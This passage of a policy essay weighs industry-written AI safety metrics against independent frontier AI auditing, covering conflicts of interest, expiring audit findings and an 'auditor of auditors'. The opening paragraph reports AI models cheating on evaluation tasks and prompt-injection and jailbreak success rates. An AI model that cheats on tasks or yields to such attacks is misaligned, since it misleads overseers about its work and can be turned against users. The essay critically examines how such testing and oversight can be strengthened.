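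The results don't look like simple favouritism. Among the models iAfrica lists, one from Google DeepMind had the highest rate of cheating on tasks. In the prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against a model from Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on 12 benchmarks. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating. These models may simply be better, or companies whose models Gray Swan tests before release may learn what kinds of test it writes, even if they never see the private items. Results from other evaluators can help separate these explanations. The two models that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's ranking also came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence that their lead in safeguards is real, though FAR.AI tested jailbreaks, not cheating.

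### What auditors could add

Critics of industry-written metrics expect them to favour the companies that write them. A company that helps write a metric knows roughly how its own models would score and can argue for a definition that suits them. Outsiders have difficulty judging whether this has happened, as the Forum's draft rating shows. Anthropic published its own early draft of a jailbreak rating, developed with partner organisations. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's draft "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but has no confirmation that the company influenced it. The drafts might also be similar simply because people with the same problem reached the same solution.

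Common standards can also protect established companies from competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could be seen as "moat digging".

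The industry's best reply is that outsiders lack the access they need to write good metrics. Someone who has never seen how a company monitors its agents might define incidents in a way the company's monitors can't detect. Brundage and colleagues accept that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. This is a good reason to consult the companies about definitions and costs, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the pass marks or decide when to retire a metric, because an auditor could get the same access without having a product to sell.

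Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a thorough check by outsiders who can see a company's confidential information. The auditors would verify the company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against the relevant standards. They would define metrics and criteria themselves instead of only checking those the company selected. They should also ensure that tests measure the intended property under realistic conditions, and protect their criteria against gaming. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a sound test of one model can miss risks from poor security or careless decisions.

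This access would make a duty to report tests enforceable. Suppose a company's computing records show 200 safety test runs before a launch, but its report omits ten of them. An auditor who compares a random sample of 30 runs with the report has about an 81% chance of finding at least one omission. An outsider who has only the report could not know that the ten runs took place. The auditor could also find tests that the company planned and then cancelled, which are the best evidence that it was avoiding a result.

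The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At the second, which is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an audit can make it harder to omit a bad result but can't guarantee that a determined company hasn't hidden one.

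Audit findings should also expire. A change to the model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests would lapse when the company replaced the filter. Readers would then have no current finding until the next test, which is better than relying on an outdated one.

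Auditors can become dependent on the companies they audit, especially if those companies pay them and can choose someone more lenient next time. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the two sides. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. These rules would be hard to apply in such a small field. 李's list of possible scientific advisers to SAFA, not all of whom had been approached, includes the founder of METR, which evaluates the companies' models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and advises the government's testing center. Christiano writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable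 behavior and results", a standard that people in his position can't meet by good intentions alone.

The auditing proposal has several co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, which could gain from more demand for audits. The proposal partly addresses this conflict with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. A body with those powers would also be a reasonable choice to decide when developers may retire a metric, since it would not publish models or sell tests of them.
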